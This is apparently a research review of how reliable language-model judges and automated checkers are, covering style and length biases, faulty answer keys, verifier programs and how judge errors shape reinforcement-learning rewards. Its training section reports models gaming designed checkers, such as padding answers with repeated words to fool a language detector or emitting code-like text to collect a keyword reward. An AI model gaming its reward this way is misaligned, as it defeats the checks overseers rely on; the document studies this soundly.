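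A panel of judges can share these mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. If a stronger model answered one of those 51 items correctly, a majority vote would reject its answer.

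## Do length and style count for or against stronger models?

A judge can reward or penalize how an answer is written, regardless of who wrote it. Researchers test for this by changing an answer's presentation but not its content, then checking whether the verdict changes. For example, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) has a model lengthen answers with redundant phrases, so a judge that prefers the longer version is rewarding length alone.

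Both versions in such a test are equally good, so no correct answer loses to a wrong one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested style against quality instead. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and used a model to remove a feature, such as length or attractive formatting, from the preferred answer and add it to the other. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts this reversed. They excluded verdicts that were wrong from the start, which keeps most of the judge's ordinary mistakes out of the measure.

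An easier approach is to check whether longer answers win more often, without rewriting them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this with 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. But the answers also differed in quality. If the longer ones happened to be worse, their lower quality could offset a judge's preference for length and leave little or no correlation.

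### When only one of two answers is correct

Older evidence suggests that judges favour stronger models' answers even when those answers are wrong. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), eight open models answered questions from three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple choice) and MATH (competition problems). The same models then judged pairs of answers without a reference, deciding whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct.

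When exactly one answer was correct and the stronger model had written it, judges did well, sometimes approaching 100% accuracy. When the weaker model had written it, their accuracy was often below 20%. These are some of the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Test | Judge's accuracy | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
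| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | AQUA-RAT | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |

The penalty here falls on the weaker model's correct answers. Llama, the judge in the first row, is weaker than Qwen 2.5 14B, having solved 47% of the MATH problems to Qwen's 64%. Llama still credited Qwen's correct answers nearly every time, but the competing answers came from a model that solved only 7%.

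The lowest figures come from very few samples. In the other 85% of cases, the judge may have marked both answers correct instead of choosing the wrong one. That would be a false acceptance but not a false rejection. In the last row, the wrong answer was the judge model's own, so self-preference could explain part of the result.

Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models mislead the judges by writing more convincingly. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers that correctly predicted a judge's verdict about 70–75% of the time from the words in the two answers, or just from the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

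This is weaker support than it seems. Llama said "both correct" in 52% of its verdicts, so a classifier that always guessed this verdict would be right about half the time. Word patterns can also reveal which model wrote an answer or what kind of problem it solves, and both help predict whether the answer is correct. The classifiers could therefore do well even if the judge considered only the mathematics.

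The judge might also side with the stronger model because both make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models are especially likely to share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that judges from different providers share errors about as much as judges from the same provider, so choosing a judge from another provider may not help much.

The questions that a very small model gets right and a much stronger one gets wrong may also be unusual. The small model may have reached the right result by faulty reasoning, which a judge could reasonably reject. Siding with the stronger model would also usually be correct. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 93% and Gemma 2 2B scored 38%, so there must be at least 738 questions that only Qwen answered correctly. There were no more than about 20 that only Gemma answered correctly. A judge that always sided with Qwen when only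 one of the two was right would be correct at least 97% of the time.

Researchers could test the style explanation directly by rewriting the weaker model's correct answers in the stronger model's style and asking the judge again. Stephan and colleagues didn't do this, so their result shows that judges favour stronger models but not why.

This preference does little harm when the aim is to rank models. All the large judges consistently picked the better model of each pair, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so more than 90% of the time. The preference matters more when a judge must pick the better answer to each question. On average, the answers Llama 3.1 70B picked were only 0.3 points more accurate than the better model's answers, and those Qwen 2.5 14B picked were 0.9 points more accurate. A judge can improve on the better model only by recognizing the questions where the weaker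 one is right, and these judges did worst on those questions.

### Formatting, length and position

Newer studies vary the presentation directly. Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that should have tied (the paper is titled *Judging the Judges*, like the earlier study by Thakur and colleagues). Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. In others, one answer was a longer version of the other, written to add detail but no new facts.

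The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the version with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the version without it. A judge that chose markdown in 88% of pairs and plain prose in 12% would score +0.76.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
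| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. Two people are too few for a precise figure, but the large gap suggests that the judges don't prefer markdown only because it is easier to read.

The judges were split on length. With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter version six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. When the shorter version was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete one in 88–100% of pairs, so none of them preferred answers simply for being short.

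Position mattered far less than formatting in this study, with scores of at most 0.04, but Soumik measured it with two identical answers, where a judge can easily see that neither is better. Norman and colleagues used different answers to the same question and found more position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices were 12.5 points away from an even split between the first and second positions, and the small model Qwen 3 8B's were 19 points away. Position probably matters more when the answers differ and the judge isn't sure which is better.

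*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference for elaborate answers makes judges pick worse ones. The researchers combined true and false statements into sets of 30 answers to a factual question. Five answers in each set contained only true statements. Some answers, regardless of accuracy, also had an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added no information. Fifteen judges compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers counted how many of the five fully correct answers ended up in each judge's top five.

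Llama 3.1 8B found only half of the correct answers. According to the fitted model, it would choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 86% of the time. GPT-4o-mini found 56% of the correct answers and would choose the elaborate version 73% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five and had almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found all five but would choose the elaborate version about 61% of the time. The results for the strongest judges come from only one to three sets each, so a small bias may have gone undetected.

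The effect of length also depends on what the added text contains. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer every time when quality was equal, but obvious filler counted against an answer. Studies of length bias can therefore disagree simply because they used different kinds of padding.

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test, but Xu and colleagues found that it still ranked the five correct answers highest. Both results can be true because Soumik's pairs gave the judge no other basis for choosing, whereas the answers in Xu's test contained false statements a good judge could detect. If a judge can't detect them, correct and wrong answers look equally good to it, and style may determine its choice. That would explain why the bias did the most damage with cheaper, weaker judges.

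### Why more comparisons can't separate quality from style

Evaluators often try to correct for length by adding it to the statistical model that turns pairwise verdicts into scores. Xu and colleagues show that this can't work from the comparisons alone. The usual model is

log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (style of A − style of B) + position effect

where style is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bias towards elaboration.

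Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time after the position effect is removed, which is a log-odds of 1. Three explanations predict the same verdicts. The elaborate answer could be one unit better and the judge unbiased (c = 0), the answers could be equally good with c = 1, or the elaborate answer could be one unit worse with c = 2.

Comparing more answers doesn't help estimate c, because for any value of c, one can adjust the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount and predict exactly the same results. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. An evaluator can, however, separate the position effect from quality by showing the same two answers in both orders.

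Correcting for length therefore depends on an assumption, usually that length is unrelated to quality. That was true in Xu and colleagues' artificial sets, so the correction helped there. But in a set of summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to be better, and the method found 43% of the best summaries with the correction, compared with 52% without it.

If a stronger model writes longer answers and wins more often, its win rate can't show how much of its lead comes from length. The same problem arises when unfamiliar answers lose more often.

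Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. In the *paired rendering design*, the evaluator writes a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and treats both as equally good. When the judge compares them, the quality terms cancel, leaving c plus the position effect. In tests with four open judges, these verdicts did contain information about c, and adding more pairs provided more of it. The design works only if the two versions are equally good, which would be harder to ensure for a proof than for a list of facts.

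The other approach is to get trusted verdicts on a few pairs, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores match those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. It was also conservative, allowing the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was unrelated to quality, even with 40 trusted verdicts. Trusted verdicts may be unavailable for answers that neither people nor existing judges can assess.

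### Confident and hedged wording

A correct answer can also lose credit for sounding unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) provides the most direct evidence in this area that a change of wording causes false rejections. The study added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to human-graded answers to trivia and search questions, then gave the judges each answer with a reference answer.

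Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded neutrally, but only 47.8% when hedges were added. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. Llama-3-70B's fell by only three points, and GPT-4-turbo's rose by two. Adding confident phrases had much less effect, and any change was usually a slight drop in acceptance.

The hedges also made Llama-3-8B much better at rejecting wrong answers (87.2%, up from 46.8%), so it had become stricter in general. It may have treated hedged answers as noncommittal and marked them down for that rather than for unfamiliar phrasing. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

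Penalizing hedges can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% to 41.4%, but lost 22.8% to 77.2% after hedges were added to its answers only. A stronger model that expresses uncertainty could therefore rank below a weaker one that doesn't.

People who marked the trivia answers against a reference were almost unaffected by hedges. Their accuracy was 87.3% on neutral answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. People seem easier to sway without a reference. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) instructed models of the time to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

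The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious wording therefore probably led people to mark some true claims as errors. However, the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their style, and the study used the researchers' own marking as the standard of truth.

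*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by changing only words such as "definitely" and "perhaps". Each of 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their trust in the system and agreement with its judgment hardly changed.

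These percentages include explanations with no errors, so they don't separate missed errors from reports of errors that weren't there. If confident wording makes people report fewer errors of any kind, it raises false acceptances and lowers false rejections, and hedged wording does the opposite. Moral judgments may also be a poor guide to how people check mathematics or code.

### When a terse or plain correct answer loses

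Short answers lose most clearly when judges compare them with longer, worse ones. In Zhou, Huang and colleagues' test, shortening the better answer and lengthening the worse one reversed 66.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, 41.2% of Qwen3-8B's and 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Moving the attractive formatting to the worse answer reversed 41.1%, 22.4% and 22.1%, respectively. Claude, a stronger judge, was much harder to mislead with length than the other two, but about as easy to mislead with formatting as the small Qwen model.

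These rates could be too low, because the researchers kept only pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer after the rewriting. They could also be too high, because judges sometimes change their verdicts for no clear reason. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes were much more lopsided, with 1,087 from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct.

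Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs where the worse answer is designed to look attractive. In one group of these pairs, people chose the longer answer 13% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's choices matched the human verdicts on 58% of the pairs. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to those verdicts, raised agreement to 86%.

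Bias of this kind can even affect the reference scores used to test judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a yes-or-no question where the correct answer, "no", had a reference score of 2, while a long jumble of unrelated text had a 4. A judge that scored both answers correctly would have been marked wrong. This single case doesn't show how common such scores are.

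None of these tests used a terse answer that was beyond the judge's own ability. In Son and colleagues' study, which comes closer, experts' correct solutions to research problems scored poorly. The results on length make it more plausible that terseness itself, and not only missing steps, lowered their scores.

Judges find it hard to tell a harmless omission from a serious one. When Park and colleagues told models to look for errors in general, the models noticed only 31% of missing steps and wrongly faulted 20% of sound explanations. When told to look specifically for missing steps, the models noticed 90% of them but wrongly faulted 50% of sound explanations. Describing each type of error worked better, with models catching 79% of the omissions and no increase in false alarms. Stronger models often go wrong by missing a case, so it makes sense to tell a judge to look for gaps. But a judge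 that takes this instruction too far will also reject correct but brief answers.

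## What happens when the correct answer is new or contradicts the answer key?

Answer keys written by experts can contain errors too. A judge that follows a wrong key rejects correct answers, just as a weaker judge does when it compares them with its own wrong answers.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found errors in the answer key to their own test. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems from current research, with their solutions. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. A formula can take many equivalent forms, and the researchers didn't want to rely on a model to recognize them, so they had the AI systems put specific values into the formulas they produced and compared the resulting numbers with the key.

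Chandra and colleagues at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems. They went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many problems were in dispute. If there were three, Astra would have scored 46 under the original key.

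The contributors were weaker judges than Astra, even though they were specialists working on problems in their own fields. As a group, they got several of the 50 problems wrong at first, while Astra got one wrong.

The corrections are convincing because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. Even if the experts knew Astra's answer when they rechecked their work, a faulty calculation would be unlikely to produce the same number. But the process could have missed a wrong key when an answer agreed with it, because there would have been no dispute to prompt a recheck.

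Siding with the model whenever it objects would also be a mistake. Without web access, Astra failed four problems, two of which it wrongly called impossible to solve.

### Faulty keys and faulty grading

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for similar errors in six existing physics benchmarks. For four of them, physicists examined the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they examined questions regardless of how the model had done. They attributed 308 errors to three sources:

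| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Correct answer graded as wrong | Model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 6% of the errors were the model's own, but this figure doesn't show how often graders rejected correct answers, because it leaves out the answers they accepted and some of the faulty questions had no single correct answer. One CritPt question, for example, asked for an energy without saying which of two standard conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four.

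The 95 grading errors are clear false rejections. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6), while the key had √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. But PHYBench's grader, a program that measures how much editing would turn one formula into the other, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

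Rejections like this one were common on PHYBench. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the physicists removed 13 of the 100 questions and a model judge replaced the original grader. Removing the questions alone could have raised the score to at most 30.5%, so if the new judge is accurate, the old grader rejected about two thirds of the model's correct answers. Model judges may handle differences in notation better. UGPhysics already used one to support its grader, and only three of the benchmark's 22 errors came from grading.

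The improvement on HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, is harder to interpret. The score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions. If the model had scored nothing on those 86, removing them would have raised its score to about 82%. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model had answered the removed questions correctly. Ansari and colleagues do report, however, that in many cases it gave a correct solution when the reference was wrong.

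CritPt keeps its reference answers private, so the physicists worked out their own. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on 56 of the challenges, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Even if every point in the published score came from those 56 challenges, the model would have scored only about 40% on them. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but without the official answers they can't say how much comes from errors in the answer key and how much from grading.

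On the four benchmarks where the physicists examined only failed questions, they could not find wrong answers that a faulty key had accepted. The audit is therefore much better evidence about false rejections than about false acceptances. Both kinds of error would also affect any model trained against these keys.

### Answers that refute the question

Sometimes a question contains a false claim, and the best answer is to say so. Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found such cases in *QEDBENCH*, a comparison of model judges with human experts. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, and seven models marked them on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty-eight experts marked the same proofs, with instructions to give full credit for any complete proof, even if it used a different approach from the reference solution. A mark of at least 0.9 counted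 as a pass.

The judges were generally more generous than the experts. The largest difference in any subject was 0.36, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in combinatorics. Across all subjects, Llama's marks were 0.106 too high on average, compared with 0.035 for GPT-5.2 Pro, the most accurate judge. GPT-5.2 Pro gave marks of 0.25 and 0.5 to answers that contained only the question and an error message.

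The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. From this and the judges' published rates, one can work out how often Llama and GPT-5.2 Pro failed a sound proof:

| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. Out of 100 proofs, it wrongly fails about 8 and wrongly passes about 13.

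A judge can also be generous overall but harsh in one subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's marks averaged 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept standard steps without an explanation, while these judges give lower marks when the steps aren't written out.

The false claim was in a problem about minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree connects all the points in a network without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree is one whose links have the lowest total weight. The problem asked for a proof that a network has only one minimum spanning tree if and only if two properties hold. But some networks with only one minimum spanning tree lack one or both properties, so the "only if" half of the statement is false.

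A statement like this could fail. Suppose one of the properties were that every division of the network into two parts has a single lightest link between them. Take three points in a row, joined by two links of weight 1. The only spanning tree uses both links. But if one part is the middle point and the other is the two end points, the two links tie for lightest.

Some solvers noticed the error and gave a counterexample, and two judges took marks off for this. DeepSeek-V3 agreed that the counterexample was valid but gave the answer 0.75 because the task was to prove the full statement. Gemini 3 Pro called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but gave the answer 0.9 because a proof was probably expected.

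A judge can make these deductions and still give inflated marks on average, because most problems don't contain a false claim. Suppose a judge marks 100 proofs, giving 30 flawed ones 0.3 too much, taking 0.25 off the only correct refutation, and marking the rest correctly. Its average mark is still almost 0.09 too high. Both errors could come from rewarding answers for doing what the question asks, which would raise the mark of a flawed proof of the stated claim and lower the mark of a refutation.

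However, this is one problem with comments from two judges. Gonzalez and colleagues don't count how often judges marked down correct refutations, so the case shows that this can happen, but we don't know how often.

This case is also less clear-cut than it seems. DeepSeek-V3 praised the answer for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having only one minimum spanning tree. An expert who marked GPT-5 Pro's answer to the same problem called this claim wrong and gave that answer 0.25. If the expert is right, DeepSeek-V3 took marks off for the correct part, missed a real mistake, and probably gave too high a mark overall.

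The experts' marks may also be wrong. On one algebra problem, they gave three solvers 0 and commented that the problem statement was flawed. They also gave GPT-5 Pro 0, commenting that its solution "states the claim is false". If the claim was false, GPT-5 Pro may have deserved credit for noticing.

In another algebra problem, experts marked solvers down for proving a false statement, while most of the model judges gave 0.9. From the judges' descriptions, the statement seems to fail only when a certain polynomial is zero, an exception many mathematicians would take for granted. At least one of the proofs had a more serious mistake, but for the others the judges' marks may have been more reasonable than the experts'.

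### Programs that accept only one route

A model can write a program that checks every answer instead of reading each one itself. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write such programs for 222 tasks, including making the right function calls, updating customer records and fixing software bugs. The models saw the same instructions as a solver would. Yin and colleagues then ran each program on valid and invalid solutions that the model had not seen. The valid ones included 1,344 variants of the reference solutions, of which 840 differed only in presentation and 504 used another implementation or route.

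Depending on the model that wrote them, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, whereas the judges in most of the studies so far were lenient. This may be because a judge reading an answer tends to accept it unless it finds a fault, while a program accepts only solutions that meet every condition its author wrote. A formal proof checker, also a program, accepts any valid derivation, but a single unnecessary condition could make these programs reject a valid solution.

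In one example, the task was to submit a customer's application for a credit card and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program with a list of permitted tools, but the list omitted a query the solver was allowed to use, which looks up the customer's past disputes without changing anything. When a valid solution used the query, the program labelled it an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", meaning an improper change to the data. The program then rejected the solution without running it to check whether the application and the reason were correct. All nine valid test solutions failed.

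Astra's own tests didn't reveal the mistake. The solution it wrote as a valid example also left out the query. The program rejected even this example because Astra had used up its allowance for running solutions, not because of the mistake. Astra acknowledged that it hadn't finished checking whether valid solutions would pass, but the program went into use unchanged.

In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to check solutions that required the raw text of a function call to be JSON, although the task didn't. The program rejected all seven valid solutions. In a different agent framework, the same model wrote a program that accepted all seven. Both programs rejected all 20 invalid solutions, so the JSON requirement didn't exclude any additional invalid ones.

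Yin and colleagues chose such cases to explain how false rejections arise, and they don't estimate how many come from requiring one form when others are also permitted. In records from nine of the models, 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every test solution for a task, including the standard reference solution. Most false rejections therefore don't look like a special penalty on unusual solutions. The other 4–12% came from programs that accepted at least one test solution, and would be a better place to look for a penalty on unfamiliar methods.

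Programs that accept more solutions aren't necessarily more accurate. When Astra reasoned longer on the function-call tasks, its programs accepted 63 more valid solutions but also 128 more invalid ones, and corrected only three earlier false acceptances. Programs written by people had similar errors. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the existing checkers or answer keys were faulty, and in 35 of these the checker had counted skipped tests as passes.

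### People as the weaker judge

People who mark models' proofs agree with one another fairly well. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 people with experience of olympiad mathematics mark 5,062 proofs by models as correct or incorrect. Two people marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each person makes mistakes independently with probability p, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

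(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 0.05, or about one wrong verdict in 20. Most disagreements arose because one person overlooked an error in the proof, which suggests that false acceptances were more common than false rejections.

The 5% figure is less informative about unfamiliar proofs. The markers could skip a proof they found too complex or convoluted, and a correct proof that uses an unusual method may be more likely to seem that way. The calculation also depends on the markers making mistakes independently. If two markers reject the same correct proof because neither recognizes the method, their agreement lowers the estimated error rate even though both are wrong.

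In a famous match of the board game Go, experts doubted a move because it was unfamiliar. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, and it estimated that a human would choose this move about once in 10,000 times. One of the English-language commentators, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

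AlphaGo could rate the move as very unlikely for a human and still choose it because its search also estimated the chance of winning. A judge that scored moves only by how likely a human was to play them would have rejected it.

AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was the best move or that it decided the game. The commentators were giving their first reactions on a live broadcast, and experts soon came to admire the move. People remember it because AlphaGo won. Strange moves rarely become famous when the player loses, so we can't tell from this case how often experts are wrong to doubt a strange move.

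In a grant review experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to expert reviewers and collected 2,130 evaluations. They measured each proposal's novelty by how much it combined topics that earlier research had not. Highly novel proposals received lower scores.

Reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores, and random assignment makes it unlikely that this was because those proposals went to harsher reviewers. But nobody knew whether the ideas in them were correct. The novel proposals may have been worse on average and deserved their lower scores, so the result doesn't show that reviewers rejected correct ideas for being novel.

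Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, which we would not expect if they simply preferred familiar work. They may notice more weaknesses in work they know well. If so, they could score a proposal lower when its idea is new to everyone, but higher when it is new only to them.

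## What does a model learn when a weaker judge supplies its reward?

When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward in training, rejecting a correct answer makes the model less likely to write that kind of answer again, whereas the same mistake in grading a finished model only lowers its score.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the judge gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If the judge accepts two of eight answers, the average is 0.25, so those two become more probable and the other six less so. If it rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from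 the problem, even if one of the answers was correct.

### When errors depend only on correctness

Gupta and Joshi give a formula for a judge whose errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. If a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate, then

expected reward = a + (1 − a − r) × true correctness

where true correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − r. The earlier judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 has a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, so a correct answer earns 0.6 more than a wrong one, where a perfect judge would give it 1 more. Training is slower but still favours correct answers. If a + r equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if it exceeds 1, wrong answers earn more than correct ones.

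Experiments broadly agree with the formula. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B learned from rewards that were reversed for 40% of the questions (a + r = 0.8). Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for only 30% of the questions, which the formula doesn't predict. In a programming experiment with a + r = 0.7, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

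With a weaker judge, a + r can exceed 1 on problems the judge can't solve. Zhou and colleagues' judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. On the hardest reasoning problems they did worse than chance, which means that a + r exceeded 1 and that training on their verdicts would favour wrong answers.

The sum of the judge's two error rates can also rise because the model being judged is strong. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers in mathematics, so training would favour correct answers only if the judge rejected fewer than 17% of them.

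### When the judge penalizes an unfamiliar method

The formula no longer holds if the judge also rejects correct answers for being unfamiliar. Suppose a model can use either of two methods, and the unfamiliar one works more often.

| | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 30% | 30% |
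| Expected reward | 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69 | 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54 |

Training favours the familiar method, even though it is less accurate. If the model goes from using each method half the time to using only the familiar one, its average reward rises from about 0.62 to 0.69 while its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

The judge's overall error rates don't reveal this. When the model uses both methods equally often, the judge accepts 75% of all correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a + r is 0.55. From these averages, the formula predicts a reward of 0.57 for the familiar method and 0.66 for the unfamiliar one, which reverses their actual order.

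Suppose a model's familiar method is correct 60% of the time and its unfamiliar method 80%, and a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers from either. In the first section's example, the stronger judge accepts 97% of familiar correct answers and 92% of unfamiliar ones, while the weaker judge accepts 95% and 75%. The stronger judge's rewards then favour the unfamiliar method (0.80 to 0.70), while the weaker judge's narrowly favour the familiar one (0.69 to 0.66). Under the weaker judge, the two methods would earn equal rewards if it accepted about 79% of unfamiliar correct answers, since 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ 0.69. With a smaller penalty than that, the unfamiliar method would still earn more.

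The example also assumes that the model can't predict which problems each method will solve. If it could, it would learn to use the unfamiliar method where the familiar one fails, because a correct unfamiliar answer earns 0.60 and a wrong familiar one only 0.30. It would use the familiar method elsewhere and lose no accuracy.

### Training against a known penalty

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using checkers whose errors they had designed. The main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, began at roughly 20% accuracy and reached 90% with a perfect checker.

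One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models stopped using that formatting and then improved almost as much as they did with the perfect checker, although the improvement came later. A more extreme checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, even though the checker had rejected nearly all correct answers at the start.

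So a model can learn to avoid what a judge penalizes, as assumed in the example with two methods. But the models could do the same arithmetic in another format or language, so avoiding the penalty didn't make their answers less accurate. When training time is limited, a delay can still lower a model's final score. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model finished at 20.4 when rejections depended on format, and at 31.2 when the training method corrected for those rejections.

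How much accuracy a model loses by avoiding a penalty should depend on what the judge finds unfamiliar. The model can usually change its wording without making the answer worse, but changing its method may reduce accuracy. If the judge rejects the correct conclusion itself, the model can earn a reward only by giving a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

Gupta and Joshi review a study that comes close to this last case. The researchers replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong ones produced by the model being trained. The loss in accuracy across five mathematics tests grew with the share of wrong answers in the key, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. However, a weaker judge's mistakes might be harder for a strong model to learn than its own.

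Egashira and colleagues found that false acceptances could do much more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", OLMo learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning, but its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with a perfect checker. Whether the behaviour that came with the word helped or hindered the arithmetic mattered more than the checker's initial error rate, which didn't predict the outcome.

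### Correct answers that rule checkers reject

Many developers train models on mathematics with a rule-based checker. Such a checker can't solve problems, but it shows what happens when the reward depends on recognizing the form of an answer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Prime Verifier, a widely used checker of this kind, rejects correct answers.

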